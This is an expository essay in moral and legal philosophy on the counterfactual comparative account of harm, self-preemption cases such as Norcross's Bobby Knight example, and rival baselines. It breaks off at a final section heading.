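# Harm, Counterfactual Baselines and the Agent's Own Wrongdoing

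## Harm, rights and the comparison with what would otherwise have happened

In moral philosophy and the theory of private law, an account of harm states when an event makes someone worse off, and by how much. To do this, it must compare the person's actual condition with some other situation, called the *baseline*. Probably the most widely held account, the counterfactual comparative account (CCA), uses as its baseline what would have happened if the event had not occurred. The CCA works well enough for most accidents, illnesses and thefts. It runs into difficulty when the person who does the damage would otherwise have done something worse, because what he did is then judged against the wrong he was ready to do. The dispute over such cases matters to the theory of rights, which concerns what people can demand of one another, and to tort law, the part of private law under which people sue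 for compensation for injuries.

### What the account holds

Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, begin with the idea, shared by many writers, that to harm someone is somehow to affect her well-being (how well her life goes for her) for the worse. The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) turns this idea into a test. In the standard wording, given in Carlson's *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (2018), an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. If she would have been worse off, the act benefits her. Purshouse, in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, credits the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg with making the idea famous. It still has committed supporters, including Feit (2023), whose book *Bad things* defends and extends it.

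The account fits in one line. Let *a* be the act, let *b* be what would have happened without it, and let W be the person's well-being over her whole life. Then:

harm of *a* = W(*b*) − W(*a*)

A positive number is a harm and a negative one a benefit.

Suppose a driver runs a red light and knocks Ana off her bicycle. The life she goes on to have scores 988, and the life she would have had if he had braked scores 1,000, so the collision harms her by 12. The units are arbitrary, and nobody can measure a life this precisely, but the account requires only that such differences make sense. Of the 12, 7 come from the pain of a broken wrist and 5 from a walking holiday that she has to cancel. The 5 count as harm even if nothing bad happens to her on the days when she would have been walking, because she still goes without something good.

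Now suppose that the X-ray of her wrist reveals a tumour which no doctor would otherwise have found in time, and that treating it adds 40 units to her life. W(*a*) rises to 1,028 and the formula gives −28, so the collision benefited her, even though it broke her wrist. Philosophers therefore separate *overall* harm, the net effect on a person's well-being, from *pro tanto* harm, a bad effect in one respect, whatever the net effect. "Harm" without a qualifier usually means overall harm. Carlson's example of the distinction is someone who breaks your leg while saving your life. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) uses surgery to show why the distinction matters. An operation that saves a patient's life benefits her overall, but its invasiveness is still a reason to develop gentler treatments, and to use one if it works as well. Hanna starts from a list by Ben Bradley, on which an event harms someone pro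 tanto if it is bad for her in itself, causes something that is bad for her in itself, or prevents something good.

### How to find *b*

W(*a*) concerns what happens to Ana, while W(*b*) concerns something that never happened. Most of the difficulty in the subject concerns W(*b*).

Philosophers usually assess "if it had been otherwise" statements using the analysis that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. There are countless worlds in which the driver does not hit Ana, including some in which nobody invented the car and some in which she won a lottery that morning. The *closest* of these is the one that differs least from the actual world. In that world the street and the traffic are the same, but the driver brakes. "She would have gone on her holiday" is true if she goes on it in that world.

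The closest world holds people's characters fixed as far as possible. Hanna discusses an example from Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), in which Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Klocksiem thinks this change of mind doesn't harm Jughead. Someone who drops a generous plan that easily was probably never going to carry it out, so Jughead goes hatless in the closest world too. Hanna agrees if Archie's motives were selfish. But suppose Archie meant well until a pretentious fashion critic mocked the hat. Then the closest world may be one in which he ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat, in which case his change of mind does harm Jughead a little. The procedure doesn't exclude an agent's vices before fixing *b*, so the selfish Archie does no harm where the well-meaning one may.

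Each act also has its own baseline. Carlson asks whether escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit you. The sensible comparison is with staying in the camp, rather than with your actual life, in which you have presumably never been near one. So to assess a possible act, we imagine a situation in which it is performed and ask what would have happened in that situation if it had not been. Carlson gives an example where this leads to an awkward result. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. The first pays $1,000, and a ring around it, too thin to aim at, pays $1,200. The second pays $100. If you had not hit the first board, your dart would have landed in the ring. If you had not hit the second, you would have missed everything. By the formula, winning $1,000 harms you by $200 and winning $100 benefits you by $100, although you have no reason to prefer the second board.

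Carlson concludes that the CCA conflicts with the platitude that we have reason to choose what would benefit us over what would harm us. Choosers can still decide well by ignoring the word "harm" and directly comparing how well off each option would leave them, but the concept of harm then plays a smaller role in guiding action than most people expect.

### Why it appeals all the same

The account is most persuasive about death. If death is simply the end of a person, it can't put her in a bad condition, because she no longer exists to be in any condition. Comparing whole lives explains how death can still harm her. Someone who dies in an accident tomorrow, and who would otherwise have had many good years, has a worse life in total than she would have had, and the difference measures how much the accident harmed her. If the years ahead would have held only suffering, the same comparison makes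 death a benefit, which also seems right.

Deprivation works in the same way. Hanna imagines a thief who steals medicine on its way to a patient who needs it to live. The thief never touches her and the medicine had not yet reached her, but the theft harms her because she would have lived without it. Smaller losses are smaller harms. *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015) discusses a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. Seana Shiffrin, who ties harm to conditions that clash severely with a person's will, holds that the loss does not harm the billionaire. Rabenberg finds that strange and thinks the loss harms him slightly. Rabenberg adds that if a thief took the money, the theft wronged the billionaire, but the loss would have harmed him even if it had not been a theft. Other rival accounts measure harm differently, for example by comparison with how the person was before.

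That last remark assumes, as Bradley proposed and Rabenberg accepts, that an account of harm should not presuppose that harming is wrong. In Bradley's example, a boulder that rolls onto a hiker by itself does her the same harm as one that somebody pushes. The CCA easily meets this requirement, because neither W nor *b* involves duties or rights. This is a merit in a theory that has to cover earthquakes as well as assaults. It also means that if the agent would otherwise have committed a crime, the crime goes into *b* like any other fact.

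### Four questions about one act

After a road accident, people tend to ask whether the collision harmed the victim, whether it infringed a right of hers, whether the driver wronged her, and what he owes her. The answers need not go together, though they do in Ana's case before the X-ray. Given what the X-ray found, the driver has benefited her overall. Yet he ran a red light and broke her wrist, and few people would say that the doctor's news removes her complaint against him.

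The vocabulary for rights here comes from Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990). A *claim* is a right that one person holds against another that the other act, or not act, in a certain way. If you have a claim against me, then other things being equal I ought to respect it. If I am going to fail, I should ask you beforehand to release me, and if I could not get a release, I may have to compensate you afterwards for the harm. Other things are not equal if, for example, I can save four lives only by kicking you in the shin. You have a claim that I not kick you, but Thomson thinks it permissible for me to kick you anyway. In her terms, I *infringe* your claim, since I do what it forbids, but I do not *violate* it, because to violate a claim is to infringe it impermissibly.

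A trespass can infringe a right without causing harm. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, supposes that I cut across your lawn without your consent. The harm is too small to matter in law and may well be nil, in which case W(*b*) equals W(*a*). I have still infringed your right and wronged you, even if it is not worth your while to do anything about it. Since you have lost nothing, I have no loss to compensate. But private law also has remedies that are not measured by loss. Where a wrongdoer has profited from the wrong, the victim can sometimes claim the profit instead, so even a remedy need not depend on harm.

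Thomson's example of a blameless injury is Day's End, in which B comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, the circuit releases a flash of electricity in the house next door and badly burns his neighbour A. B has plainly harmed A, and Thomson argues that he has also infringed a claim of A's, whether or not he was at fault. If B had known what the switch would do and had flipped it anyway, everyone would agree that he infringed a claim, and she cannot see how A could have a claim against being burned *culpably* without having a claim against being burned. Yet in her view B does not have to compensate A, partly because he was not at fault.

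Philosophers use "wrong" differently, so they disagree about whether B wronged A. Thomson uses "ought" to mean what a person ought to do given all the facts, including those he cannot know. In that sense B ought not to have touched the switch, so by her definitions he violated A's claim and wronged him, though blamelessly. Ramakrishnan discusses the same example in *What Is a Tort?* (2026) and argues that whether someone infringes a right against injury depends on what he actually does, while whether he wrongs anyone depends on how he responds to the reasons he can reasonably be aware of. B knew nothing of the danger, so on this view he wronged nobody. The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "wrong", since both writers think B infringed a right and was not at fault. Ramakrishnan's sense is closer to everyday speech and more useful for discussing misconduct.

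People often harm others without infringing their rights. Ripstein observes that if you lure customers away from my shop, you harm me but do me no legal wrong. *Damages for Privileged Harm*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, follows Oliver Wendell Holmes in calling such harm "privileged", meaning that one person may impose it on another without legal liability. In a stronger example from Ramakrishnan, the agent acts wrongly by negligently killing a rare wild animal that a zookeeper was about to capture and exhibit. The zookeeper loses the profit, but he owes her nothing because she did not own the animal. The philosopher Nicolas Cornell, whom Ramakrishnan answers in a note, disagrees, holding that a person who suffers loss through another's wrongdoing is entitled to compensation for that reason alone.

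Someone can also owe compensation to a person he has not wronged. Ramakrishnan imagines a factory owner whose fumes endanger the lives of nearby residents and the soil of a neighbouring plot. Running the factory is negligent because of the danger to the residents. But the factory owner has excellent evidence that whoever owns the plot is a shareholder who has happily agreed to the risk. The evidence is misleading, and the fumes ruin the plot. Surely he must compensate its owner, although he was not careless towards her, because he had good reason to believe she had consented. Ripstein and many other tort theorists would dispute the general claim. They hold that damages exist to redress a wrong done to the person who sues, a view most famously stated in Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928).

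### How harm gives a claim its strength

Harm still matters in Thomson's theory of rights because it helps determine how much it takes to override a claim. Saving four lives is enough to justify a kick in the shin that leaves a bruise, but a surgeon may not cut up one healthy young man to save five patients with his organs, though the net gain is also four lives. Thomson's explanation is that the worse the agent makes things for the holder of a claim by infringing it, the more *stringent* the claim is, and the more good it takes to make infringing it permissible. She calls this the Aggravation Principle and warns that it will need qualifying. It implies that if someone has a disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal, the claim against kicking him is as strong as the claim against killing him.

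The size of a harm can strengthen a claim only where there is a claim to begin with. In Hanna's example, Batman intends to give Robin a great deal of money and then changes his mind. On the CCA, this may harm Robin a great deal, but Batman hardly has a decisive reason to give him the money. Hanna replies that the size of a harm is distinct from its moral weight, which may depend on other matters, including rights. Critics suspect that this concedes too much. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the CCA does not fit the moral importance people ordinarily attach to harm, and rejects Feit's defence that harm should play a smaller part in moral theory. Thomson's scheme eases the worry, at least in Batman's case, because Robin has no claim to the money that the size of his loss could strengthen.

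The Aggravation Principle does not specify what "worse" is relative to. Thomson's 1990 account of harm compared the victim with how she had been before, as Rabenberg notes, and Thomson later moved to a counterfactual view. The choice of comparison affects how strong a claim is. If the driver would otherwise have braked, Ana's claim that he not hit her is based on a harm of 12. But suppose that if he had not hit her at the lights, he would have run her over on purpose at the next corner. W(*b*) − W(*a*) is then negative, and if the strength of her claim depends on that number, she has hardly any claim against the collision.

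## How an agent's own misconduct lowers the baseline

The driver who would have run Ana over at the next corner resembles the best-known villain in the literature on harm. The philosopher Alastair Norcross introduced him in 2005 and named him after Bobby Knight, an American basketball coach known for his bad temper.

### Knight and the philosopher

Immerman quotes the original case in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*. Knight seizes a philosopher by the neck and chokes her. By the time people drag him off, she has a partly crushed windpipe and lasting damage to her voice. Later writers mostly use Hanna's shorter version, in which the philosopher is a man named Phil. Knight, who thinks Phil has slighted him, applies what he has learned about managing his anger and chokes Phil. He would otherwise have dismembered him.

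Suppose that Phil's life scores 100 if Knight leaves him alone, 60 if Knight chokes him and 10 if Knight pulls off his arms. We are assessing the choking, so W(*a*) is 60. In the closest world in which Knight doesn't choke Phil, Knight is just as furious and pulls off Phil's arms, so W(*b*) is 10.

harm of the choking = 10 − 60 = −50

On the CCA, Knight has therefore benefited Phil by 50, even though Phil is 40 worse off than if Knight had left him alone. Immerman imagines Knight explaining this to Phil, who grants that dismemberment would have been worse but replies that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him in peace. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether to compare Phil's outcome with 10, his level if dismembered, or 100, his level if left alone.

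A defender of the CCA might say that Knight at least did Phil pro tanto harm. The choking damaged Phil's voice, and a man without arms can still talk, so Phil would have been better off in that respect without the choking. Johansson and Risberg answer this reply with a case in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. The Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed the one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman would not then have been better off in any respect. So if an act does pro tanto harm only when the victim would have been better off in some respect without it, the Joker did Batman no pro tanto harm. Bradley's list of pro tanto harms gives a better answer because it includes anything that causes pain. Johansson and Risberg object that any such addition is ad hoc, because it comes from outside the CCA and leaves it unclear what pro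 tanto and overall harm have in common.

Philosophers call it *preemption* when one harmful event prevents another that would have been as bad or worse. Knight's case is *self-preemption*, because he prevents a further wrong of his own. A referee doubted that the tear gas case is preemption, since it doesn't involve two potential causes, one of which stops the other from having its effect. Johansson and Risberg reply that it is a counterexample to the CCA whatever we call it.

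### Four ways to lower the baseline

Knight's character lowers the baseline. If he would otherwise have shoved Phil, leaving him at 90, the same choking harms Phil by 30. If he would have choked Phil just as badly a minute later, the harm is zero, and if he would have killed him, leaving him at 0, the choking benefits Phil by 60. Eggleston (2025) concludes in *Some Acts Really Harm* that the more malevolent a person is, the more likely the account is to classify his cruel acts as benefits. Conversely, the kinder a person is, the more likely it is to classify his kind acts as harms. In an example of Immerman's, someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words but would otherwise have offered her a meal out, which would have pleased her more, so the kind words harm her according to the formula.

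These results assume that there is a fact about what the agent would have done. A real Knight might have dismembered Phil or might have let him go. Carlson concludes that if his dart thrower likewise might or might not have hit the more valuable ring, then on the CCA the throw neither harms nor benefits him. By that reasoning, the choking doesn't harm Phil either, as long as Knight *might* have done something worse.

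A second way is to arrange a backup. Vince wants to break Lena's hand, which would reduce her score from 100 to 70. He phones an accomplice and tells him to do it if Vince loses his nerve. Vince then breaks her hand himself. If he had not, the accomplice would have, so W(*b*) is also 70 and the blow does no harm. If Vince had told the accomplice to break both hands, leaving her at 45, his own blow would benefit her by 25. Hanna notes the same effect in a milder case. Batman decides against giving Robin some golf clubs, but the Joker would have prevented Robin from getting them anyway, so the CCA no longer implies that Batman's decision harms Robin. Few people can choose to have a worse temper, but even a perfectly calm attacker can arrange a backup if he has a willing accomplice.

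An agent can also lower the baseline by an earlier wrong that leaves the victim in need. Suppose a man secretly poisons Mara and then sells her the only antidote for most of her savings. Her life would have scored 100 without the poison. It scores 75 after she buys the antidote and would have scored 20 if she had died that day. Because the poisoning came before the sale, she is still poisoned in the closest world without the sale. So W(*b*) for the sale is 20, and the sale benefits her by 55. Mara faces no second attack, so the baseline is low only because of what the seller has already done to her. What he may do next, including whether he may charge her, is a separate question.

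Finally, the agent may have a duty that he was going to breach anyway. A pharmacy pays Owen to deliver medicine to Ruth, who will score 90 with it and 30 without it. Owen sells it to someone else. If he had not found a buyer, he would have left the parcel in his van and gone fishing. Ruth scores 30 either way, so by the formula the sale does her no harm, although she scores 60 less than she would have if he had done his job. The case has the same structure as that of the selfish Archie and the hat, but the formula does not account for the fact that Ruth has a claim to her medicine, whereas Jughead had no claim to the hat.

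### One act or the whole course of conduct

Vince phoned the accomplice and broke Lena's hand. If he hadn't made the call, he would still have broken her hand, so the call did no harm. If he hadn't broken it, the accomplice would have, so the blow did no harm either. If he had done neither, she would have scored 100 instead of 70. The two acts together therefore harmed her by 30, although neither act harmed her individually.

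The poisoning harms Mara by 25, because she ends up at 75 and would otherwise have been at 100. The sale benefits her by 55. Counted separately, the poisoner's two acts add up to a benefit of 30, yet together they leave her 25 worse off than if he had done neither.

Rabenberg gives a purer case, in which someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it to its original state. He thinks the break harms you and the repair benefits you. Suppose your well-being would be 100 with the arm intact and 70 with it broken. On the CCA, the break does you no overall harm, because you end up with the 100 you would have had anyway, while the repair benefits you by 30.

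| Agent | First act | Second act | Sum of the two | Whole course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vince | call: 0 | blow: 0 | 0 | harm of 30 |
| Poisoner | poisoning: harm of 25 | sale: benefit of 55 | benefit of 30 | harm of 25 |
| Arm-breaker | break: 0 | repair: benefit of 30 | benefit of 30 | 0 |

The sums go wrong because each comparison removes one act and leaves the other in place. This counts the antidote twice, first as reducing the harm of the poisoning and then as a benefit in its own right. We could instead take the acts in order. The poison takes Mara from 100 to 20, a harm of 80, and the antidote takes her from 20 to 75, a benefit of 55, so the total is a harm of 25. These figures add up, but only because we measured the poisoning as if no sale had followed. The CCA doesn't allow this, because it compares lives as they actually go, and Mara's includes the sale.

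Some defenders of the CCA have extended it to groups of acts, following a suggestion by Derek Parfit. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, examine the most developed proposals. The basic case has two gunmen, X and Y, who independently shoot Z at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. By the CCA neither shot harms Z. The extension makes the two shots harmful together, even though neither is harmful by itself. In its simplest form it has two conditions:

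1. The person would have been better off if none of the acts in the group had occurred.
2. No smaller group taken from within it meets condition 1.

Condition 2 excludes irrelevant events, such as a blackbird singing during the shooting. Vince's call and blow meet both conditions, so together they harm Lena. That seems right, and it is natural to say this of one person's conduct towards another.

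The extension has problems as a general theory, though. Suppose two people each inject Z with a substance that is harmless alone, and the mixture kills him. Z would have survived if either injection had been left out, so each meets condition 1 on its own and the pair fails condition 2. If a single poisoner gave both, each of his acts would harm Z, but his conduct as a whole would not. Feit's version is more permissive, since it also counts any collection of harmful minimal groups as harmful. Carlson and colleagues test it on a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache, when one would have cured it and the second only adds heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one pill, whichever it was, so each pill harms him, and on Feit's version the pair does too. But he would have been worse off with no pills at all, so if benefit is the mirror image of harm, the pair also benefits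 him overall, which contradicts the verdict that it harms him.

Membership of a harmful group also means little, because an act can belong to such a group without doing any harm itself. In another of their cases, X shoots Z dead, and Y, who would otherwise have killed Z, fires into the corpse. The two shots form a harmful group, yet Y's shot did nothing to Z. Vince's blow and his phone call likewise form a harmful group, although it was the blow that broke Lena's hand and the accomplice he phoned never left home.

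These accounts can't handle Knight's case, because they cover only events that occur, and the dismemberment never occurred. Grouping the choking with Knight's fit of rage doesn't help, because he would have left Phil alone if he had not lost his temper. The rage therefore meets condition 1 by itself, and the choking is excluded from the group. The accounts would then imply that Knight's rage harmed Phil but the choking did not.

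There is also no obvious rule for where a course of conduct begins and ends. Suppose the poisoner had instead stolen Mara's car and, ten years later, sold her the antidote to someone else's poison. Few people would treat the two acts as one course of conduct. Courts face a related difficulty when one injury follows another.

### Whether it matters who would have done worse

The arithmetic doesn't depend on the source of the worse fate. Suppose Knight would otherwise have left Phil alone, but a rival coach was waiting outside to dismember Phil and ran off when he heard the noise. Or suppose Phil was about to step in front of a bus, which went past while Knight was choking him. If Phil would have ended up at 10, the choking benefits him by 50 in either case. In Carlson's own example, you break my nose with your fist, and if you hadn't, a blow from a baseball bat would have injured me more.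 Carlson doesn't specify where that blow would have come from. He expects many people to find it plainly false that the punch benefited me.

The three versions of Phil's case still feel different. In the bus version, we are tempted to treat the choking as an assault that happened to turn out well, like the collision that led to Ana's X-ray. Hardly anyone would be tempted to do so when the threat is Knight's own. One explanation is that the harm is the same throughout but Phil's complaint changes. Bradley's boulder case supports this. Losing one's arms should likewise be equally bad whether a coach or a bus is responsible, and escaping that fate should be worth the same. But Knight's options differ. If he alone threatened Phil, he could have left him at 100 at any moment by walking away. Johansson and Risberg's tear gas case is similar, since the Joker could leave Batman alone. If Knight walks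 away in the bus version, Phil dies or loses his limbs. Phil can therefore demand the missing 40 from Knight when the threat is Knight's own, but can't demand it of anyone in the bus version unless Knight could have held him back more gently.

The other explanation is that the harm itself differs. If we take away everything Knight does to Phil, Phil is at 100 in the original case and at 10 in the other two. On this view, Knight harms Phil only when the threat is his own. The view doesn't presuppose that harming is wrong, since it depends only on which influences come from Knight. So one can hold that self-preemption is special without bringing duties into the definition of harm, but this requires a different baseline from the CCA's. Someone who wants to keep the CCA has to attribute the difference to Phil's complaint, and then explain how he can have a serious complaint about an act that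 left him 50 better off.

### Bradley's proposal to do without harm

The CCA's supporters take these cases as seriously as its critics do. Feit, who defends the account, wrote in 2015 that its results in preemption cases are "disastrous". In *The preemption problem* (2019), Johansson and Risberg examined a number of attempted repairs and concluded that none of them works. The problem recurred in versions of the account that philosophers had modified to avoid it, and they took this as a sign that the account should be abandoned. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), which discusses Immerman's proposal, still reports that many regard preemption as the most important challenge to the CCA.

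*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* argues that objections from special cases have limited force, and that the main problem is the account's failure in most ordinary cases. According to the paper, in a typical case of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful act nor true that he would not have been. This would extend the uncertainty about Knight to nearly every act, which is a more serious objection to the account than a wrong answer in the case of the homicidal coach.

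Bradley drew the most radical conclusion, that moral theory should stop using the notion of harm. In 2012 he argued that preemption and the related problem of omissions, such as Batman's keeping the golf clubs, were very serious problems for the CCA, and he thought its rivals fared no better. He wanted harm to "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and suspected that moral judgement distorts our use of it, because we are more likely to call an act harmful if we think it wrong. His view allows that Knight had reason to leave Phil alone, but he thought we should state such reasons in other terms.

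Johansson and Risberg answer Bradley in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. They argue that the failure of the existing theories doesn't show that the concept is a jumble. And if moral judgement does distort our verdicts about harm, a theorist should be able to explain away the verdicts that don't fit. A defender of the CCA might try this with Knight and say that we call the choking a harm because we are appalled by it. This probably doesn't explain everything, since the same pattern appears where nobody does wrong. In their example, a stock market crash damages the economy even if another crash at least as bad would otherwise have happened. They conclude that to harm someone is to affect her well-being for the worse, and that no purely counterfactual test captures this. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) also takes up Bradley's challenge. It examines several claims in support of scepticism,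 including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds that none of them provides a good case for it.

Norcross, who invented the Knight case, is closer to Bradley. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), he discusses someone who presses a button that puts a victim in terrible pain. She could just as easily have pressed another button that would have spared him entirely, while pressing none would have been slightly worse for him than what she did. Norcross argues that even if we have to say she benefited him, this doesn't make her choice any better. In his view, how each option would have left the victim is all that matters morally about the choice, so harm has no fundamental part to play.

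That works well for judging what Knight did. He had options worth 100, 60 and 10 to Phil and took the middle one, although the best would have required no sacrifice from him. It works less well for Phil's claim, because Thomson's Aggravation Principle requires a single figure for how much worse Knight made things, and the list of options doesn't determine whether to subtract 60 from 100 or from 10. Compensation raises the same problem, so dropping the word "harm" doesn't resolve either question.

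### Three ways out

The obvious response is to change the baseline. Phil's reply suggests comparing the choking with what would have happened if Knight had done nothing to him. That restores a harm of 40, but it doesn't solve Mara's case, because she dies if the poisoner does nothing. We could instead compare her situation with what the agent owed her. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the problem to the CCA's use of one criterion for every act, and proposes prioritizing the alternatives relevant in the situation. A replacement has to deal with all four ways of lowering the baseline, and it must not imply that generous people do harm.

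Alternatively, one can keep the CCA and loosen the link between harm and rights. A trespasser can infringe an owner's right without harming him, so perhaps Knight can benefit Phil by 50 and still infringe a claim as strong as anyone's claim not to be choked. Then W(*b*) − W(*a*) can't determine the strength of a claim, at least where the agent's own misconduct has determined W(*b*). This view therefore needs another measure of strength, and a reason for using it here when the ordinary difference works well enough in the case of Ana and the red light.

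The remaining option is to accept the discount. According to Carlson and colleagues, Björn Petersson holds that the CCA needs no modification, because making a difference for the worse is essential to harming someone. Knight made no such difference to Phil, given what he would otherwise have done. This is defensible as a claim about well-being, and we can still call Knight vicious. It is much harder to accept if the size of the harm also determines how strong Phil's claim is or what Knight must pay him. Vince would then owe Lena compensation for a broken hand if he acted alone, but could avoid owing it by telephoning a friend first.

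## Baselines that make no reference to duty

Many philosophers conclude from cases like Bradley's boulder that the right baseline should make no reference to duties or rights, and they have looked for one that still supports Phil's complaint. Some keep the CCA's comparison with what would have happened but change which possibility counts. Others drop that comparison and look at how the person was before the act, or at the condition the act leaves her in.

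### If the agent had done nothing

Immerman turns Phil's reply to Knight into a definition. On this *worse than nothing* account, you harm someone if and only if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing to her. The choking therefore harms Phil by 40, whatever Knight's temper. The account also gives better results for generous people. Someone who offers the sad friend kind words instead of a meal out doesn't harm her, because she would have stayed sad if nobody had done anything.

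The account works best at separating threats that come from the agent from threats that come from elsewhere. Immerman imagines a rescuer who dislocates a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the way of a drunk driver. She would have died if he had done nothing, so he benefits her, even if he has to push her so roughly that she breaks both legs. Knight can't claim to have rescued Phil, because Knight was the only danger. Immerman thinks the account could extend to things that have no duties, so that an earthquake would harm someone if it left her worse off than she would have been if it had not affected her.

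"Nothing" here covers only the period in which the agent acts, which matters for Vince and Mara. If Vince had stood still at the moment of the blow, his accomplice would have broken Lena's hand, so the blow still does no harm. If the poisoner had done nothing at the moment of the sale, Mara would have died, so the sale still benefits her by 55. Immerman faces a similar choice in a case where Batman gives Robin some golf clubs and then takes them back. Batman's conduct as a whole leaves Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but taking the clubs back leaves Robin worse off than he was a moment earlier. Immerman accepts both verdicts because our intuitions conflict too. By the same method, the poisoning and the sale together harm Mara by 25, while the sale alone benefits her. Both figures are correct, but the account gives no reason to use one rather than the other when Mara asks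 for her money back.

Johansson and Risberg raise a more basic objection in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. He would still have kicked Brian if he had not sung. Suppose that Brian's well-being would be 100 if Alexander did nothing to him, that the kick lowers it by 30 and that the song raises it by 10. Brian ends up at 80, so the account implies that the song harmed him by 20. Now suppose that Alexandra gives Brianna a softer kick, which lowers her well-being from 100 by 10, and a lovelier song, which raises it by 30. Brianna ends up at 120, so the account implies that the kick does not harm her and, if benefit mirrors harm, that it even benefits her. The CCA gives the right answer in both cases because it removes only the act being assessed and leaves the other in place. Immerman's baseline removes too much of the agent's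 conduct from the comparison here, whereas the CCA keeps too much of it in Knight's case.

Johansson and Risberg consider several repairs. One could insist that Alexandra performs a single act of singing-while-kicking, but this is an odd view of actions, and it rules out the obvious description that she did one harmful thing and one harmless thing. One could instead ask whether the *person* harmed Brianna, or whether her total effect on Brianna was harmful. But Alexandra kicked her, and to harm someone is to do something that harms her. A subtler repair compares the act with a world in which the agent omits it and does nothing in its place. Alexander would then presumably still kick, so the song is harmless. But suppose he only wants to show off his ability to do two things at once. He wouldn't have bothered to kick without the song or a substitute, so the song again counts as harmful.

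The last repair asks how the victim would have fared if the agent had done *only* the act in question. It gives the right answer in the cases of the kicks and the songs. It fails when someone injects two chemicals that together cause enormous pleasure, though either alone would cause enormous pain, because it counts each injection as a harm even though the person is enjoying the result.

The total-effect version is a little more defensible than Johansson and Risberg allow, since we often do want to know how someone has treated another person overall. But it measures claims poorly. Brianna's complaint is about the kick, and an attacker shouldn't be able to weaken that complaint by singing well. So the objection defeats Immerman's definition as it stands, but it doesn't affect the verdict on Knight, because Knight does only one thing to Phil.

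Johansson and Risberg now admit that an earlier objection of theirs was weaker. In their example, Phil asks Bobby Knight the way to the library, and Bobby chokes him. Bobby would otherwise have given him correct directions. But if Bobby had done nothing, Phil would have wandered into another building, where Bobby's equally aggressive brother Billy would have choked him. The worse than nothing account therefore implies that Bobby did no harm. Johansson and Risberg still find that wrong, but concede that someone could defend it, because events that had nothing to do with Bobby would have led to Phil being choked anyway.

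### Sorting acts by intention or description

Hanna keeps the CCA for earthquakes and illnesses and changes it for free acts. A free act harms someone overall if and only if she is better off in the closest world where the agent doesn't freely perform an act *of that type*. The intention behind the act determines its type. Knight chokes Phil in order to hurt him, and would otherwise have dismembered him for the same reason. In the closest world where Knight doesn't try to hurt Phil, he leaves him alone, so the choking is a harm. The account also correctly implies that the kind words are not a harm. They were meant to cheer up a friend, and without that aim there would have been neither words nor a meal.

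Hanna argues that Phil has good reason to wish that Knight had not choked him, whatever else Knight had in mind, because Knight was free to refrain. If Knight had lost control of himself and choking Phil was the only way to stop himself from doing worse, Hanna thinks the CCA's original verdict would be correct. He compares this case with someone who feels himself turning into the Hulk and roughly locks you in a basement before he can smash you. The argument assumes that free agents could have acted otherwise. Hanna accepts this, and says that if it is false, the CCA needs no revision.

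Knight also meant to restrain himself, though, and if he had not done so, Phil would have lost his arms. To avoid classifying the choking as an act of restraint, Hanna counts only *fundamental* intentions, which explain both what the agent did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight's wish to hurt Phil explains both, as well as why he restrained himself no further.

Eric Vogelstein puts a harder case to Hanna. Knight wants to steal Phil's life savings and knows that he will refrain only if he kicks Phil first, because kicking Phil will make him feel sorry for Phil. The kick is meant to prevent the theft, while the theft would have been meant to make Knight rich, so the two acts seem to differ in type, which would make the kick a benefit to Phil. Hanna replies with a dilemma. If Knight can't control what he will do later, the kick really is a benefit. If he is simply unwilling to give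 up the theft unless he gets to kick Phil, his fundamental intention is to steal *or* kick, and the kick harms Phil after all.

This reply probably doesn't cover Immerman's counterexample. Suppose Knight sincerely believes that beating people with a baseball bat makes them better. If he had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him by beating him with the bat, and Phil would have been worse off. Hanna's account then implies that the choking did no harm. Hanna suspects that when an agent's fundamental intentions truly diverge, he has lost control in some important way, but Knight is only mistaken about what a beating does. We could attribute a broader intention to him, such as beating Phil for one reason or another, but then we would be choosing the intention to fit the verdict.

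The verdict in Mara's case also depends on motive. If the seller poisoned her in order to sell her the antidote, both acts belong to one scheme to get her savings, and the closest world without any act of that type may be one in which nobody poisoned her. In that case, the sale harms her by 25. If he poisoned her out of spite and thought of the money later, the sale benefits her by 55, even though she survives and is equally poor in both cases.

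Fred Feldman, whose proposal Immerman applies to Knight, instead evaluates what happened under each description separately. "Knight chokes Phil" and "Knight attacks Phil" pick out different states of affairs. If Knight hadn't choked Phil, Phil would have been dismembered, so the choking isn't harmful. But if Knight hadn't attacked him at all, Phil would have been left in peace, so the attack is harmful. Critics objected that Feldman was evaluating abstract objects rather than events. Feit pointed out that Feldman could restate the view in terms of events, but he would then have to treat the choking and the attack as two events that happen in the same place at the same time.

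Immerman objects that we want to call the choking itself harmful. This may be less serious for a theory of rights, since Phil presumably has a claim that Knight not attack him at all. A bigger problem is that many descriptions fit the episode. "Knight restrains himself" is also true of it, and that state of affairs benefits Phil. Hanna at least offers a reason for setting it aside. Feldman's view also implies that the kind words are harmful under one description and the cheering-up is beneficial under another.

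### Letting the conversation choose

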